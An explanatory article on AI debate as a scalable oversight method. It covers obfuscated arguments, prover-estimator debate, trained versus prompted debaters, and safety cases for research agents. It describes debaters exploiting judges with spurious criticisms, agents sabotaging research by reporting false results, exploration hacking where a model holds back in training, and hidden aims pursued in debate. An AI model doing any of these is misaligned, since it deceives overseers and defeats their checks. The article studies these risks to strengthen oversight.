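1. Alice makes four claims: that there is no divisor from 2 to 23, none from 24 to 45, none from 46 to 67, and none from 68 to 89. If all four were true, the number would be prime.
2. Bob runs a primality test, a quick calculation that can show that a number has divisors without finding them. He now knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false, but not which.
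3. Bob has to challenge one claim. He guesses and has a one in four chance of picking the false one.
4. Alice splits the range he picked into four smaller ranges and again claims that none contains a divisor. Bob guesses again.
5. When the ranges are small enough, the judge checks the last one. After two rounds, Bob has a 1 in 16 chance of having reached the error. On a larger number with five rounds, it would be 1 in 1,024.
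6. The judge almost always finds that the last claim is true, so Alice wins.

With a number this small, Bob could try all 88 possible divisors. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, so searching for a divisor is hopeless even though a primality test is still quick. The honest player cannot find the half that contains the error here, although he always could in the debate about counting primes that Irving and colleagues described in 2018.

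Bob can tell the judge that he is sure there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which every step that anyone checks turns out to be true. Michael and colleagues note that the original proposal let the judge treat a debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable evidence for it. Obfuscated arguments undermine that inference.

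Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number example would defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that finding a divisor is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof behind his test. They found honest and obfuscated arguments about physics harder to tell apart. As far as they could tell, it was possible to construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments about the same questions were also long, and two of them had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities for a single step differed at most by about 100% to 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step.

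Alice can follow their general recipe without knowing whether her answer is true. She picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues for the claim, argues that it implies her answer, and repeats the procedure for each part. She ends up either defending something true or relying on so many plausible falsehoods that she can support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano had already added rules against other tactics, but none of them solved this problem. One of these rules lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent, which exposes shifts in the meaning of a word.

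The honest advantage could grow as debaters get stronger and then reverse because of obfuscation. A weak dishonest debater makes mistakes that its opponent can find. A stronger one might write an argument whose flaw it cannot find itself, and the honest debater's extra skill would then help only if that debater could search the whole argument. Tests on short stories would not reveal this problem, because a single verified quotation often settles the dispute. A high honest win rate on stories, even one that rises with debater strength, is therefore little evidence about questions that need long arguments.

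A researcher could test for obfuscation by having the honest debater privately name the step it considers faulty before it replies. On questions with known errors, the researcher could measure the share of cases in which the debater correctly identifies the conclusion as false but misidentifies the faulty step. If this share rises as both debaters get stronger, the advantage is at risk even if the honest side still wins most debates.

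### Estimating where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to win against such arguments without locating the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives probabilities for the claims instead of having to choose one to attack. Alice then has to pick one claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains or loses according to how far off he was.

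In the example with 8,051, Bob can say that exactly one of the four claims is false and that he has no idea which. This gives each claim a 75% chance of being true but gives the number no chance of being prime. Suppose Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, and she picks a range and bets that 75% is too low. Three times in four the claim is true and she gains 0.25, and one time in four it is false and she loses 0.75. Her average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if she bet that 75% is too high. Since she can't gain on average from an error she can't locate, hiding the error from everyone no longer gives an advantage.

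If Alice knew the divisor was 83, she could pick one of the other ranges and gain 0.25 every time. The main theorem deals with this by allowing Bob somewhat more computation than Alice, including the use of her abilities. It shows that Bob can then always choose probabilities that Alice cannot reliably distinguish from the truth.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- **An honest prover must know the answers.** She has to be able to split the question into smaller ones that she can answer correctly all the way down.
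- **The argument must be stable.** Small doubts about the individual claims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.
- **Each claim must split into only a few parts.** The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten.
- **Training must reach the right kind of equilibrium.** Alice has to settle on the best strategy she can find, given that Bob will respond to it as well as possible.
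- **The final human judgements must be right.** The theory treats them as the truth.

Stability is the main restriction on which questions the method can handle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of all studies have found effective. The majority would not change even if up to a sixth of the studies had critical flaws. They measure stability with a number ρ, such that if each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. For the drug, ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ can be 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could make it certain that the proof fails somewhere.

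When the only available argument is unstable, the method rejects it even if it is correct. This makes the method less useful but does not reward false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical claims as proofs for a computer to check, and debate claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers the average over questions, so the judge could still be unreliable on some types of question. At equilibrium, Alice's answers are right with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε here limits how often the assumptions may fail. If ε is 2%, she is right on more than 90% of questions, but her wrong answers could all be on one type of question. The learning signal can also be weak. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, training could take on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to receive a useful signal.

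The result is also purely theoretical. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because it needs the true answers. This shows that a good estimator exists, but experiments would have to show whether training finds one. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the researchers found and fixed. The honest win rate used in ordinary debate cannot test this method, because Bob no longer defends an answer. Researchers would instead have to compare Alice's rewards for true and false answers, as the agent score difference does.

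### Prompted debaters and debaters trained to win

Most measurements use models prompted to argue for one side. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues pointed out that such measurements are weak evidence of what debate would reward during training. The theoretical guarantees apply to debaters that have learned to play as well as they can, and a prompted model may fall far short of that.

A more specific objection is that models trained to be honest may be poor liars, even when they don't concede. Sudhir and colleagues accept that all such experiments, including their own, assume current models can imitate dishonest behaviour reasonably well.

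If the honest advantage is 200 rating points, the honest side wins 76% of debates between equal debaters. If training makes the debater 100 points better at defending false answers and no better at defending true ones, the honest win rate falls to 64%. If the improvement is 250 points, it falls to 43%, and defending the false answer wins more often. Gains of this size are realistic, since the debater that Arnesen and colleagues trained improved by about that much at defending false answers, though it improved slightly more at defending true ones.

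That result is the best reply to the objection, because it shows that a debater can become much better at lying without the honest side losing its lead. But it comes from one small model arguing about stories, with its quotations checked. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, models wrote well-rated arguments against their own views, which also suggests that prompted models can argue well for answers they reject.

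The objection matters less for labelling than for training. If a developer labels answers with the same honesty-trained models that the researchers tested, the models' reluctance to lie is part of the system, and the measured win rate includes it. Training, however, rewards the debater for overcoming that reluctance.

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a generator and a critic against a fixed judge. The generator has the true side when its solution is right, and otherwise the critic does. To check whether the judge could still tell right solutions from wrong ones, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. A judge that accepted every solution would be 75% accurate if three quarters of the solutions were right, but its coefficient would be 0.

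The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with a word-limited one. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it faster, but adding a round for the generator to answer the critic offset this. In another experiment, the researchers used prompts to make the models misaligned at the start of training. Accuracy still rose with and without debate, but it peaked higher with debate, and the judge stayed more reliable. This is some evidence that the results do not depend on models already trying to be honest, although a prompt is a weaker source of dishonesty than a learned goal.

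Kenton and colleagues nevertheless think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. They report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the generator's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems in that experiment were too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning. The two results could also mean that the outcome depends on details of the rules, such as the word limit. An honest win rate measured before training doesn't show which outcome to expect, so developers need to keep measuring it during training.

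### What developers and institutes ask for

Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats debate as its main example of amplified oversight, or using AI to help people supervise AI. Under the plan, the rules of a debate must ensure that a debater that tells the truth and explains it well doesn't lose to arguments that are merely hard to refute. Debate fails at its purpose if an honest debater can't counter bad-faith arguments efficiently. A high average win rate for honest debaters is not enough to meet this condition, because it must hold against the best dishonest strategy available. The plan doesn't set a minimum honest win rate.

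Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out in more detail what a developer would have to prove. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the system advises the developers but cannot run code. Another works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a report. The developers then reset the data centre. The developer has to support four claims, and a measured honest advantage is more relevant to some of them than to others.

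| What the developer must show | What a measured honest advantage contributes |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play | Little, because a debater may be holding back |
| Debaters at that level make mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases | The most direct evidence, if the debaters are strong and the questions are like those in actual use |
| With continued training, the share of mistakes stays below ε during deployment | Something, if researchers keep repeating the measurement |
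| Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Nothing, because this depends on how the company uses the system |

The safety case leaves ε and ε′ as symbols, so it doesn't set a threshold for the honest win rate. The share of questions on which the false answer usually wins is a better first estimate of ε′ than the share of debates the honest side loses, because the same win rate can lead to different numbers of mistakes. Once training is complete, a 90% win rate leads to no mistakes with the steady judge but to mistakes on 10% of questions with the patchy judge.

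Buhl and colleagues can accept an average error rate because they limit the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few wrong answers can do only a little damage before the developers retrain the system. If the system answers 1,000 questions between updates and ε is 1%, the developers have to be able to tolerate about ten wrong answers, even if all ten concern the same safety test. In a high-stakes setting, a single wrong answer could be too many, so even a low average error rate would not be reassuring.

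Researchers also need to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. A model could, for example, never use its best counterarguments, and researchers would then measure the wrong honest advantage. One of the tests Buhl and colleagues suggest is to keep training the opponent while the debater under examination stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, that is evidence it was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument of this kind. Elasky and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments used debate to label answers for training, state that they did not test the full safety case.

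*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case from the perspective of established safety engineering, where a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life. It argues that alignment safety cases too often serve to justify a system after it has been developed. On that view, a developer should measure the honest advantage from the start of training, on questions chosen because a wrong answer could do harm.

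*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that a debater can pursue a hidden aim, such as passing on information unrelated to the question, even when the judge always picks the true answer. If several arguments would win, the debater can choose one that serves that aim.
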